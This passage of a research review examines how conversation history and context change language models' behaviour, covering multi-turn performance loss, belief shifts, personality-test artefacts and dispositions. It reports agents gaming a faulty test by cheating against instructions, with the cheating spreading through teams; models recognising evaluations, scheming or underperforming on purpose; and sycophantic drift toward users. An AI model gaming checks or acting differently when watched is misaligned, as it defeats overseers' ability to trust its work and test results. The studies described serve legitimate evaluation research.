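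Later models still have the problem, though it is smaller in the best ones. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison on the same kinds of task in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*. GPT-5.6 Luna lost 14 points in the gradual format, Grok 4.5 lost 16, GPT-4o 19, DeepSeek V3.2 21 and Qwen3-14B 22. Grok scored highest when it received the whole instruction at once, but Luna lost fewer points.

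They then tested how much of the loss came from the models' own earlier replies. In 2,973 finished conversations, they kept the user's messages, replaced every model reply except the last with the word "Acknowledged", and had the model write the last reply again. Scores rose by 2.7 points on average (95% interval: 1.3 to 4.1), a small part of the 19 points that the five models had lost on average.

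The average combines large gains and large losses. Replacing the replies raised scores by 22 points on tasks that required calls to other software, but lowered them by 13 points on programming, perhaps because it deleted useful drafts. It improved the scores of four of the models and lowered DeepSeek V3.2's by 15 points. On tasks with a right or wrong answer, it turned 51% of failures into successes and 15% of successes into failures. The length of the history doesn't explain these effects, because repeating "Acknowledged" until each reply was as long as the original gave almost the same average result.

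Li and colleagues also replaced one reply at a time in 237 conversations that had gone badly. In 64% of them, at least one replacement improved the final score, but most replacements changed nothing. The 64% probably overstates how often a single reply was to blame, because some conversations chosen for going badly would have gone better on any new attempt, and each had several chances to improve. When the researchers repeated 60 of the most effective replacements twice more, 43 had the same kind of effect every time.

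Other studies find similar losses. In *ThReadMed-QA* (2026), which uses real patients' questions, GPT-5's average score fell from 75 on the opening question to 59 on the next, and every model tested got worse. This may be because follow-up questions are harder, a problem that Laban and colleagues avoided by keeping the task the same. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation* (2026) found a similar loss on questions that require several facts. The loss persisted when the models could search for documents, partly because splitting up a question changes what the search finds.

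However, a long history does not always harm performance. *MIRAGE* (2026) tests whether personal assistants can use evidence from earlier in a conversation. GPT-5 answered 76 of 100 questions correctly in all three conversation states tested. Five open models did much worse, with losses of 43% to 100% on the benchmark's measure of degradation.

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, argue that the models get lost because they misread what the user wants, not because they lack the ability to do the task. This fits the small decline in good runs that Laban and colleagues found. If they are right, a test with complete instructions can measure a model's ability correctly and still overestimate how often users get a right answer.

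### Shifts in judgements and stated beliefs

A conversation can change a model's judgements as well as move it away from its Assistant persona. Temkit (2026), in *AMEL*, measured the direct effect of a conversation history by writing it for the model. Twelve models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, judged whether code was ready for use, whether a forum comment was appropriate, or whether a meal was healthy. Each question followed 5 to 50 similar questions in the context, with answers that were 90% "yes" or 90% "no".

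The earlier answers moved the probability of a "no" by about 5 percentage points on average. The paper's text consistently describes this as a shift towards the earlier answers, but under its formula the negative scores would mean a shift away from them, so the sign in the formula is probably reversed. The effect was about twice as large when the model had started out uncertain, as expected for near ties. Fifty earlier answers had no more effect than five. The software could not read 7% of the responses, and the effect would nearly vanish if all of those had gone against the pattern.

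A shift this small implies a low *b* in the formula above, so a model that wrote its own history would amplify its existing tendency only slightly. Feedback therefore seems weak for short, separate judgements and much stronger when each answer builds on the last, as in the tasks Laban and colleagues used.

Arguments can have a much larger effect. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, asked models a question, gave them a task, and asked the question again. In debates, two models argued opposite sides of a moral dilemma or of whether to answer a risky request. In the persuasion task, one model spent ten rounds trying to change another's mind. Other models read up to 80,000 words by political or historical figures, or researched them online, before answering political survey questions. The table shows how often the second answer differed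 from the first.

| Model | Debate | Persuasion | Reading | Research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 55% | 73% | 14% | 2% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 25% | 27% | 18% | 11% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44% | 38% | 12% | 10% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24% | 24% | 7% | 5% |

GPT-5 changed its answers more than Claude 4 Sonnet after a debate, but less after reading. This looks like an interaction between weights and context, though the two activities also used different questions. The most effective method of persuasion also differed between models. Some answers would presumably have changed anyway if the models had just been asked again, so the differences between activities are more informative than the percentages themselves.

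Geng and colleagues also had the models choose actions that implied an opinion. After debates, 18 to 41% of these choices changed. When one model tried to persuade another, stated beliefs changed mostly in the first few rounds, while choices of action kept changing as the conversation grew longer. A short test of stated beliefs could therefore miss later changes in a model's actions.

The general outlook of a text may affect a model's answers more than the particular information or arguments in it. When the researchers hid up to 200 of the most relevant sentences in conservative texts, Grok 4 still changed 83 to 90% of its answers, compared with 90% for the full texts. However, this test used only ten survey questions.

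Ordinary disagreement from a user can have similar effects. *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026) tracked models' positions over five turns with simulated users, some of whom took a side. The models kept the same position throughout in only 31.5% of 289 conversations. In 44% of the conversations where the user took a side, the model moved from a different position to the user's.

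### Cheating among agents

An agent's context may also contain the work of other agents, often copies of itself. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 preregistered experiments on how cheating spreads in such groups, using six commercial models and 20,111 agents. Each agent had to solve a programming problem in which one of the tests was wrong, so correct code always failed it. The instructions forbade writing code just to satisfy a particular test, and told agents to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. Agents could act honestly by submitting correct code that failed or reporting the faulty test, or they could cheat by writing code that gave the wrong answer the test expected.

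When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of everyone's code, which software marked as accepted if it passed the tests. When the record contained a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% of agents cheated, compared with 4% when it contained only honest work. Teammates would probably tend to cheat on the same problems even without seeing each other's code, which would exaggerate this difference. But the rates were similar when Vaid planted the cheat in the record. The table gives results for GPT-5.6 Luna, the model used in most of the experiments.

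| What the agent saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| The problem alone | 7% |
| A statement that code passing the visible tests is accepted | 44% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had almost always rejected | 34% |
| An accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the decision | 68% |
| An accepted cheat | 96% |

These figures come from different experiments, but they suggest two causes. An agent that sees a teammate cheat learns a method that works, which would explain why a third of agents cheated even after seeing a cheat rejected. Agents also seem to treat the accepted label as permission, since changing only the label on the same code had a large effect and agents often gave the acceptance as their reason for copying.

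Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, each of which saw the code of six neighbours without labels. One planted agent cheated in every round. On the first problem, the share of agents who cheated rose from 11% to 30% over the next three rounds. Overall, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Agents were not randomly assigned cheating neighbours, so this comparison is weaker causal evidence than the experiments with labels.

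Warnings from honest agents helped most before a cheat had been accepted. After a message about the faulty test, 20% of agents cheated when the teammate's cheat had no label, compared with 82% when the record marked it as accepted.

Cheating depended heavily on what was in the context. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated on a second problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. None of the 3,055 agents cheated on the second problem in the networks.

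The effect of an accepted cheat in the record also depended on the model's weights. Claude Opus 5.5 still reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. With no accepted cheats in the record, 9% of GPT-4.1 agents and 17% of GPT-5.6 Terra agents cheated. A single accepted cheat raised the rates to 86% for GPT-4.1 and 58% for GPT-5.6 Terra. The difference between 9% and 17% could be chance, but someone who tested the models only without accepted cheats would have had no reason to expect GPT-4.1 to do so much worse in a team.

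The 7% is a sound measurement of how GPT-5.6 Luna behaves on these problems when it works alone. That rate and the rate in a team that has accepted a cheat are different points on the model's reaction norm, and solo runs would not reveal the second. Teams of copies also create feedback, because whatever one copy does becomes part of the others' environment. Flynn and Dickens call the human equivalent a social multiplier. When some basketball players improve, for example, the others have to improve as well. A developer therefore has to test a team to predict how it will behave.

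All of Vaid's problems were programming tasks that could be passed only by cheating, and in most of the experiments the first cheat was planted. The results show how readily cheating can spread, but not how often it would start in ordinary work.

### Tests that models recognise as tests

Some contexts contain signs that the model is being tested, such as an artificial scenario or a question with an obvious scoring rule. Researchers call a model's ability to detect that it is being tested *evaluation awareness*. A model might behave better because it infers that someone is watching, or worse because it infers that nothing real is at stake. It might also deliberately underperform on a test of its abilities.

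An evaluator can reduce the influence of any one system prompt by testing many and averaging the results. But if the model recognises every prompt as part of a test, averaging does not remove the effect of that recognition, because it is present in all the results. Testing is then a context of its own, and behaviour there may not carry over to ordinary use.

In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured how well twelve models can tell tests from real use. They collected 413 transcripts of tests and 333 of real conversations and coding sessions, and asked each model several questions about where each transcript came from. Their main measure is the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real transcript, so guessing would score 0.5. Scores ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus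 4.6, and the newest model from each of the three companies did better than its predecessors. Using a different set of transcripts, Needham and colleagues (2025) found scores of up to 0.83 overall and 0.95 for agents' work.

These measurements are themselves sensitive to prompts. GPT-5.4 almost never identified some realistic work tasks from a benchmark as a test when it had to judge the likely motive behind them, but it did so about 90% of the time when asked where the same transcripts came from. A question about testing may also suggest the answer, and a model that can recognise a test when asked may not do so unprompted.

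Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues summarise some evidence that models recognise tests without being prompted to. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned about being tested in up to a third of runs in which it schemed. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 reports that the share of cases in which the model mentioned being tested rose from 20% to 80% during training. These figures may be too low, because a model can recognise a test without writing that it has. The system card for Claude Mythos Preview also discusses this limitation.

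The best evidence that recognising a test changes a model's behaviour comes from experiments that alter its activations. Abdelnabi and Salem (2025), Tim Hua and colleagues (2025) and Anthropic's system cards for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 all report that changing a model's internal representation of being tested changed its safety-relevant behaviour. A correlation between mentioning a test and behaving well is weaker evidence, because some scenarios could easily cause both.

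The accuracy of a test result depends on both how often the model recognises a test and how often it mistakes real use for one. Suppose a model does something harmful 2% of the time when it thinks it is being tested and 12% of the time when it doesn't. If it thinks it is being tested in 80% of tests and 50% of real tasks, the harmful behaviour will occur in 4% of tests and 7% of real tasks. If it thought so in 80% of both, the two rates would be equal, even though the model still behaved differently when it suspected a test.

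One response to the problem is therefore to make tests more like real use. The 50% in the example is plausible. In one experiment by Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, six models judging real coding sessions gave the answer that indicated a test about half the time. For a group of standard benchmarks, three of the strongest models gave that answer more than 83% of the time. These figures come from different sets of questions, but they suggest that a test built from real sessions would be harder to recognise.

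Researchers at OpenAI proposed such a method in 2025. They take a real conversation, remove the last reply and have the model under test write a new one. This keeps the user's own words and most of the history, but it also keeps traces of whichever model wrote the earlier replies. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues found that all the models tended to judge transcripts written by Claude models as more real than those by GPT or Gemini models, and the difference remained after the last nine messages had been rewritten. A realistic test may therefore need earlier replies written by the tested model or a closely related one. Real conversations also rarely contain the dangerous situations that evaluators most want to test.

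Another reply is to measure recognition inside the model. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), a probe distinguished test prompts from ordinary ones in the activations of all six models studied, scoring above 0.7 on the same scale at the best layer. A probe does not depend on what the model writes about the test, but it may detect a difference in style between the two sets of prompts that does not affect what the model does.

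Changing the activations avoids that weakness. If an evaluator suppresses the representation of being tested and the model behaves the same way, she has some reason to trust the original result. If it behaves worse, the difference gives her an estimate of how much bad behavior the original test missed, although the intervention may also have changed something else. Outside researchers do not have access to the activations of the leading commercial models, so for those models the check depends largely on the developers.

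## Whether personality tests and belief measures find stable traits

Anyone can give a language model a personality questionnaire, because the test needs no access to the model's activations. The model rates statements such as "I worry about things" from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and its combined ratings form a profile. Researchers have published many of these profiles, often treating them as descriptions of the model in any context.

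Two studies from 2026 reached different but compatible results about whether such measurements find anything stable, because they made different comparisons. One compared models and found that differences in their personality scores came mostly from a tendency to give high or low ratings regardless of the statement. The other compared cases within one capable model and found that a single number predicted how the model would answer sixteen different questions about the same case.

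### Forward and reverse items

In *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026) gave 56 models a 300-item test of the Big Five traits and compared their answers with those of 20,993 people. Ten models were commercial, including versions of Claude and GPT-5.4, and the rest were open-weight, with 1 to 70 billion parameters. The researchers also used 24 measures of risk-taking, a mix of questionnaires and gambling tasks, which 1,507 people had already completed.

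Agreeing with a *forward-keyed* item indicates more of a trait, while agreeing with a *reverse-keyed* item indicates less of it. For neuroticism, "I worry about things" is forward-keyed and "I keep my cool" is reverse-keyed. Someone who agrees strongly with both probably has a *response bias*, a tendency to pick one end of the scale whatever the item says.

Meyer and colleagues model each answer as

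*x* = *m* + *k*(*θ* − *m*) + *b* + noise

where *m* is the midpoint of the scale, *θ* is the respondent's level of the trait, *b* is the response bias, and *k* is 1 for a forward item and −1 for a reverse item. With noise averaged out, a respondent's mean answer is *θ* + *b* on the forward items and 2*m* − *θ* + *b* on the reverse items.

Suppose the midpoint is 3. A respondent with a trait level of 4 and no bias averages 4 on forward items and 2 on reverse items. A respondent with a trait level of 3 and a bias of 1 averages 4 on both kinds of items. The two respondents would get the same score on forward items alone, even though only the first is more neurotic than the midpoint.

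The same reasoning works for a whole group. If respondents differ mainly in the trait, those with high forward averages have low reverse averages, so the two averages have a negative correlation. If they differ mainly in bias, both averages rise and fall together, and the correlation is positive. Formally, the covariance of the two averages is the variance of *b* minus the variance of *θ*. Each average has a variance equal to the sum of those two variances, so if the correlation is *ρ*,

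*share of variance due to bias* = (1 + *ρ*)/2

For neuroticism, the correlation was −0.82 among people and +0.68 among models, so bias accounted for 9% of the variation between people and 84% of the variation between models. Across all five traits, bias accounted for 9–16% of the variation between people and 81–90% of the variation between models. Excluding the five models that gave every item the same rating lowers the range for models only to about 78–87%.

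Response bias can also make a bad measurement look reliable. Psychologists usually check whether the items of a scale correlate with one another, and if nearly all the items are forward-keyed, a bias makes them correlate just as a trait would. Across the models, the average correlation between items was 0.61 on measures with few or no reverse items and about zero on measures where half the items were reversed. Over all 29 measures, the share of reverse items correlated with this apparent consistency at −0.95 for models and −0.41 for people. The pattern persisted when Meyer and colleagues flipped the order of the answer options or let models see their earlier answers. High reliability figures for a model's profile are therefore weak evidence of a trait unless the test balances forward-keyed and reverse items.

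More capable models had less bias, but the trend was weak. Among the open-weight models, larger ones were slightly less biased, and the relationship was not statistically significant for any trait. The commercial models were less biased than the open-weight ones. Their typical bias was about the same as the median person's on agreeableness and conscientiousness, and about twice the median person's on openness and extraversion. These comparisons are rough because there were only ten commercial models.

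### Traits that every model shares

Meyer and colleagues conclude that the profiles are not properties of the models themselves, but this doesn't follow from the variance shares alone. Almost everyone is born with two legs, and most exceptions come from accidents, so the number of legs has a heritability close to zero. Yet people have two legs because of their genes, and the number is very stable. Similarly, if post-training gave every chat model the same calm character, the models would not differ in neuroticism, and bias would account for nearly all the remaining variation.

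Suppose three models all have a neuroticism of 2, with biases of −0.5, 0 and +0.5. Their forward averages are 1.5, 2 and 2.5, and their reverse averages are 3.5, 4 and 4.5. The correlation between forward and reverse averages is +1, so bias accounts for 100% of the variation between the models. But all three rate "I keep my cool" higher than "I worry about things", as a calm character would.

The data fit this account only partly. The models' estimated trait levels were mostly near the midpoint. A model that ignores the items' content would also score there, because its forward and reverse averages are equal. The clustering could mean that the models share a moderate personality or that many of them barely respond to the items' content.

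In *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements*, Tosato, Helbling and colleagues (2025) found more distinctive scores. Larger models, answering as the default Assistant, scored higher on openness, conscientiousness, extraversion and agreeableness and lower on neuroticism, narcissism and psychopathy. Some scores were more extreme than people's usually are. Their Big Five test mixes forward and reverse items, so a simple preference for high or low ratings could not easily produce this pattern. Half of the open-weight models that Meyer and colleagues tested had 7.5 billion parameters or fewer, which may partly explain why so many scored near the midpoint.

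Meyer and colleagues warn against concluding that models have no dispositions. Some items, such as "I like to go to parties", hardly apply to a language model, and a better test might find traits that this one missed. The team also found that a model's bias was fairly stable in direction and size across measures of the same type. The bias is therefore a reproducible property of the weights under these prompts, but not the property the questionnaire is meant to measure.

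To find out whether a model has a trait that other models share, a researcher could give the model many balanced sets of items in many contexts and check whether its estimated trait level stays on the same side of the midpoint. She could also include models trained to have different characters, since a good personality test should separate a model trained to be anxious from one trained to be calm. Geneticists can similarly show that genes control the number of legs by finding mutations that change it. She could also check whether the scores predict what the model does outside the questionnaire.

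Kriegmair and Wulff (2026), in *Machine individuality*, looked for differences between models that response bias cannot explain. Ten open-weight models rated over 100,000 words on 14 scales, such as how exciting or how moral each word is, and gave every rating five times. The analysis uses the variance model described earlier, with words in place of contexts. A model's general tendency to give high ratings is its weights effect, and its unusual ratings of particular words are the interaction.

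On average, 32% of the variance came from differences between words on which the models agreed, and 17% came from the interaction. The interaction's share ranged from 5% for how pleasant a word is to 34% for whether it seems masculine or feminine. A model's unusual ratings on one scale were also easier to predict from its own unusual ratings on the other scales than from those of other models. This is good evidence that models differ in more than response bias. But the models gave only numbers in response to isolated rating requests, and Kriegmair and Wulff leave open whether the differences persist in richer contexts or affect what the models do.

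### One degree of belief behind sixteen answers

In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) tested whether a model's answers about a case are consistent with a single belief. They inferred the belief from what the model writes, whereas the truth probes in the section on personas read it from activations.

Nine models judged 500 cases in each of three domains. In the first, they decided whether a patient had chronic kidney disease, given details such as age, weight and medical history. In the second, they read the transcript of a game of Werewolf and judged whether a particular player was secretly a werewolf. In the third, they predicted which of two conditions in a social science experiment would produce the higher average result.

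Each model answered 16 prompts about every case. Three asked how likely something was, as a number, on a five-point scale or as a choice between ranges. The other 13 asked for a decision. One of these was a plain question, such as whether to screen the patient, and the remaining 12 specified how cautious to be. For example, a prompt might tell the model to

- screen the patient if the probability of disease is at least 20%,
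- treat a missed case as four times as costly as a needless screening, or
- consider a bet that gains 4 points if the patient has the disease and loses 1 point otherwise.

All three have the same threshold of 20%. At that probability, the bet's expected gain (0.2 × 4 = 0.8 points) equals its expected loss (0.8 × 1 = 0.8 points), so a model that maximises its expected score should accept only when the probability is higher.

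The statistical model gives each case a hidden number *z* between 0 and 1, which represents the language model's degree of belief. The probabilities that the language model states vary randomly around *z*. For each decision prompt,

log odds of acting = *α* + *β* × log odds of *z*

where *β* is positive, so a stronger belief always makes action more likely. Each prompt has its own *α* and *β*, which stay the same for all the cases in a domain. The language model is equally likely to act or not when the log odds of *z* equal −*α*/*β*, and a larger *β* makes the switch around that threshold sharper. If the threshold is 20% and *β* is 2, a belief of 10% leads to action 16% of the time and a belief of 50% leads to action 94% of the time.

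Smolin and Wilder estimated *α* and *β* from one set of cases. On new cases, they inferred *z* from the three likelihood answers alone and used it to predict the 13 decisions, then did the reverse. They scored the predictions by *concordance*, which is how often the prediction correctly ranked two cases on which the language model's actual answers differed. Guessing would score 0.5. Highly capable models scored between 0.8 and 0.95, while less capable ones scored much lower. Giving each case two hidden numbers instead of one did not improve the predictions.

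For the most capable models, predictions stayed accurate when the researchers fitted the statistical model to two of the three framings (thresholds, costs and bets) and tested it on the third. They also stayed accurate for a new domain, and for a new framing and domain together. Weaker models often required a higher probability to accept a bet than to act on an equivalent threshold, but the strongest models showed almost no such difference. Asking the best models for a probability gave over 90% of the predictive performance of using all their other answers, so an evaluator may not need 16 prompts.

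Concordance compares cases within one model, so response bias has little effect on it. If a model leans towards option A on some prompt, *α* changes for that prompt, but the model's ranking of the patients doesn't. A model could therefore have a strong bias on a personality test and a high concordance here.

High concordance is also easier to achieve when cases differ widely, since almost any sensible method would rank an elderly patient with diabetes above a healthy young one. The transfer to new framings is more impressive because the thresholds must carry over as well as the ranking.

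All 16 prompts asked about the same case in different ways and gave the model the same facts. None assigned a persona, embedded the question in a school essay or placed it after a long argument. A model could score perfectly on this test and still judge the same patient differently when playing a worried parent.

A model's belief can also change as it reasons. In a further experiment, DeepSeek V3.2 and Gemma 3 12B each wrote five separate pieces of reasoning about a case and gave five probabilities after each one. For a given case, about half of the variation in these probabilities was associated with which piece of reasoning preceded them. This doesn't show how many percentage points the reasoning moved the answers. Answers that followed a different piece of reasoning helped to predict a given answer, but usually less well than answers that followed the same piece. Two instances with the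 same weights and the same question can therefore come to hold somewhat different beliefs because of what each has written.

### Personality scores after a change of scene

Personality scores also depend on the situation that the prompt describes. Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *PTCBENCH*, gave a standard Big Five test to four models and two agent systems. Under neutral conditions, scores barely varied over five trials. The researchers then told each system that it was in one of six places, such as a bar or a workplace, or had been through one of six life events, such as a marriage or the loss of a job. When told about a divorce, GPT-4o-mini scored 10.3 points lower on extraversion and 11.6 points higher on neuroticism, on scales with a maximum of 60. (The paper also reports large changes for Claude Sonnet 4 after a divorce, but its summary table shows almost none, so those figures are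 unreliable.)

These changes are hard to interpret because the prompts told the models to take the situation into account. When the situation was a divorce, for example, GPT-4o-mini's answers may show only how it would portray a divorced person. Task framing raised the same doubt.

The two agent systems, AutoGen and CAMEL, provide cleaner evidence that context matters. Both ran on GPT-4o-mini, so the differences in their scores must come from the prompts and software around the model. In several of the places, conscientiousness fell by about 2 points in GPT-4o-mini itself, 4 to 6 in CAMEL and nearly 20 in AutoGen. Their scores under neutral conditions also differed.

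Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do AI Personas Grow?*, used newer models and better controls. They created 100 personas, gave each a Big Five test, had it reflect on a life event and then repeated the test. Scores changed more than they did between two tests with no event, and the changes persisted when the event was reworded and were still detectable after three turns of unrelated conversation. But the models' scores changed about as often on traits that the event is not known to affect in people as on traits that it is known to affect. The match between score changes and the personas' choices in concrete scenarios was also limited and varied by model. Describing an event therefore has a repeatable effect on test scores, but that effect is a poor guide to how a person would change and may not predict what the persona would do.

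### Repeated tests and earlier answers

Researchers disagree about whether scores are stable even when the scenario stays the same. *A Comparative Study of Large Language Models and Human Personality Traits* (2025) reports that scores vary greatly when models retake a test. Stability depends on the model and on what changes between attempts.

In *CAPE*, Sandhan, Cheng and colleagues (2025) gave seven models a 120-item test three times at temperature zero. Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.1 8B answered every item the same way all three times, while GPT-4 Turbo did so for 84% of them. When the researchers changed the order of the answer options, agreement fell to between 8% and 54%, depending on the model. Identical scores on a repeated test may therefore show only that the software is deterministic.

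Tosato and colleagues measured these effects on a larger scale, using 250 question orders and 100 paraphrases of each question. Larger models were more consistent, but even in those with over 400 billion parameters, answers to individual questions typically varied by more than 0.3 points on a five-point scale. Reasoning before answering usually increased the variation, perhaps because a model produced different justifications on different runs.

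This is more consistent with the stable scores in *PTCBENCH* than it seems. A trait score averages many answers, so independent variations partly cancel. If nine answers vary independently, each with a standard deviation of 0.3, their average has a standard deviation of 0.1. But the variations are not independent if one answer influences the next, which can happen when a model takes the whole test in a single conversation.

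Tosato and colleagues found that keeping earlier questions and answers in the context made models with fewer than 50 billion parameters much less consistent across paraphrases, but made the four larger models more consistent. Sandhan and colleagues found a similar pattern, with some exceptions. With the history included, agreement across paraphrases rose from 54% to 85% for GPT-4 Turbo and from 47% to 73% for Llama 3.3 70B, but fell from 55% to 51% for Llama 3.1 8B. The history also changed the scores, most in GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo, so a model can become more consistent while appearing to have a different personality.

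Consistent answers within a conversation are weak evidence of a trait, because models copy their earlier answers and would look consistent even without one. In a 120-item test by Sandhan and colleagues, models normally chose the neutral middle option for only two or three items. When the researchers falsified the history so that the model seemed to have chosen that option every time, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo chose it for 30 to 35 items, and Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.1 8B chose it for all of them.

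### Which properties hold across which changes

A model's questionnaire score can stay stable while its behaviour changes. In *Stable Personas* (2026), models with a strongly expressed persona gave nearly the same self-reports at turns 6 and 18 of a conversation, but observers rated the persona as weaker by turn 18. *Your LLM, Your Style* (2026) measured 20 patterns of behaviour and found that they differed substantially from questionnaire answers about the same traits. The behaviour was reproducible while the model kept one role, such as making its own decisions, but shifted when the model gave advice or carried out tasks instead.

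Stability across conversation topics is also limited. *Stick to your Role!* (2024) had models play a set of characters and tested whether the characters' ranking by how much they held each value stayed the same after conversations on different topics. In every model tested, this ranking was less stable than it is among people, though these models are now old.

| Property | Holds across | Changes with |
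|---|---|---|
| Response bias (Meyer and colleagues) | measures of the same type | a switch between questionnaires and tasks |
| Degree of belief about a case, in capable models (Smolin and Wilder) | 16 ways of asking | the model's own reasoning |
| Average trait scores (Yu and colleagues) | repeated neutral tests | described places and events, agent software |
| Answers to single test items (Sandhan and colleagues) | exact repeats, in some models | order of options, paraphrase, earlier answers |
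| Patterns of behaviour (*Your LLM, Your Style*) | prompts that keep the same role | a switch from deciding to advising or doing tasks |

The degree of belief has the strongest support, since it predicted answers to types of questions that the researchers had held back. But the personality studies varied the scene and conversation history, which the belief study did not, so the table doesn't show that beliefs are more stable than personality. For a fair comparison, researchers would ask a model about the same 500 patients under several personas and after long conversations, then check whether the thresholds and beliefs inferred in one context predict its decisions in the others.

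## What a disposition is, and whether weights, conversations or personas have it

Researchers have found few properties of language models that hold in every context. Models could still have dispositions, because ordinary dispositions are conditional too. A glass is fragile because it would break if someone struck it, and it is just as fragile when packed in foam that would keep a blow from breaking it. The entry *Dispositions* in the *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy* describes a vase that is fragile even though its owner hopes it will never be in conditions that would shatter it.

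### Fragile glass and fixed weights

Dispositions are hard to define. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Rudolf Carnap proposed in the early twentieth century that something placed in water is soluble if and only if it dissolves. This leaves open whether a sugar lump that stays dry is soluble. Later definitions therefore refer to what *would* happen. Hájek's *Minkish dispositions* sets out a version that David Lewis called the simple conditional analysis. Something is disposed to give a response to a stimulus if and only if it would give that response if it underwent the stimulus.

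The glass in the foam is a counterexample, because it is fragile but wouldn't break if someone struck the box. Philosophers call this *masking*. The opposite, *mimicking*, occurs when a sturdy object breaks for a reason other than fragility, like a steel cup attached to a bomb that goes off at the slightest tap. *Lewis' conditional analysis of dispositions revisited and revised* proposes a change to the definition meant to handle both. A third problem comes from Lewis's story, retold in *On Two Recent Defenses of The Simple Conditional Analysis of Disposition-Ascriptions*, of a sorcerer who protects a fragile glass whenever someone is about to strike it. If he does this by making the glass tough, it is no longer fragile when it is struck.

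These problems don't arise for a language model if the stimulus is the entire context, because then nothing outside the stimulus can interfere. The weights exactly determine the model's whole reaction norm, including its responses to prompts that nobody will ever write.

This is true of any weights, even random ones, so it isn't very informative. It also gives too many dispositions to list. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰ possible contexts of just 100 tokens. A disposition is useful for prediction only if a short description of it covers many contexts, including new ones. One example is the single degree of belief that predicted a capable model's answers to sixteen questions.

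Short descriptions mention only part of the context, so the problem of masking returns. Suppose that a model tends to cheat when it cannot complete a task honestly, but doesn't cheat when the system prompt forbids it or the task looks like a test. The system prompt might mask the tendency to cheat, like the foam around the glass, or it might be part of what makes the product honest. Which description fits depends on whether the people who use the model will keep that system prompt.

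A conversation can also change what an instance would do next. In *Finkish Dispositions*, Lewis points out that dispositions come and go, and that we can cause these changes. Glass-blowers anneal a new joint to make it less fragile, and annoyances can make a man irascible. Similarly, a long argument might make one instance more likely to agree with its user, although the weights keep the same dispositions.

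### The person–situation debate

Psychologists long disputed whether people behave consistently enough to be said to have traits. In the 1920s, Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May gave thousands of schoolchildren opportunities to cheat, lie and steal. A child's honesty in one situation poorly predicted honesty in another, with correlations averaging about 0.2. Walter Mischel drew on such results in *Personality and Assessment* (1968) to argue that broad traits predict behaviour badly. Correlations between people's behaviour in different situations rarely exceeded about 0.3.

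One reply, which Seymour Epstein developed in the late 1970s, was that a single act is a poor measure of anything. If any two acts have a correlation of *r*, the correlation between two separate averages of *n* acts each is

*n* × *r* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*)

When *r* is 0.2, averages of 10 acts correlate at 0.71 and averages of 25 acts correlate at 0.86. Epstein found the same pattern in records of people's daily lives, where averages over many days were much more stable than single days.

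However, averaging doesn't make the next act much easier to predict. Even a perfect average would correlate at only √0.2, or about 0.45, with a single new act. Epstein's reply therefore supports using traits to predict what people do in the long run, but Mischel's challenge still applies to predicting a single act.

Mischel later argued that the variation between situations is itself part of a person's character. He and Yuichi Shoda (1995) drew on observations of children at a summer camp in five kinds of situation, such as when another child teased them or an adult warned them. Two children could be equally aggressive overall, but one was aggressive mostly when adults gave warnings and the other mostly when other children approached. These patterns tended to recur across separate sets of observations. Mischel and Shoda described them as "if … then" profiles, which link each situation to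 a behaviour.

William Fleeson (2001) combined the two ideas by treating a trait as a distribution of momentary states. He had people report their behavior several times a day for about two weeks. Most people acted in both introverted and extraverted ways, but each person's average was very stable.

The "if … then" profile carries over best to language models, because it is a reaction norm with psychologically meaningful situations as the environments. Researchers can measure it more precisely in models than in people, because they can test copies of the same model. Deciding which situations to compare is difficult. Mischel and Shoda emphasised the features that matter to the person, such as whether a remark feels like a threat, but a model's behaviour can also depend heavily on features few people would have guessed, such as spacing and capital letters.

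Averaging carries over to models only if there is an agreed mix of contexts to average over. A person's life supplies that mix, but a model has too many different uses to supply one. Averages also hide the profile of behavior across contexts. Yuan (2026), in *The Dual Nature of LLM Persona*, similarly criticizes personality questionnaires for models because they usually yield only overall scores and discard how the answers within an instance vary together. Fleeson's distributions also need an agreed mix, and his stable average may not describe anything a model does. If a model lies 2% of the time in half of its conversations and 90% of the time in the other half, its average of 46% is wrong for both halves.

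People also remember earlier situations, so all their behaviour belongs to one connected life. Two conversations with the same model usually share only the weights. We therefore have to decide which conversations, or parts of them, belong to the same profile before we can say whether that profile is stable.

### The weights as the bearer of the disposition

Suppose a model answers questions about used cars. As the Assistant, it gives false answers about a car's accident history 2% of the time. When the system prompt tells it to play Ray, a dealer who lies to close a sale, the rate is 90%. Is this model disposed to be honest?

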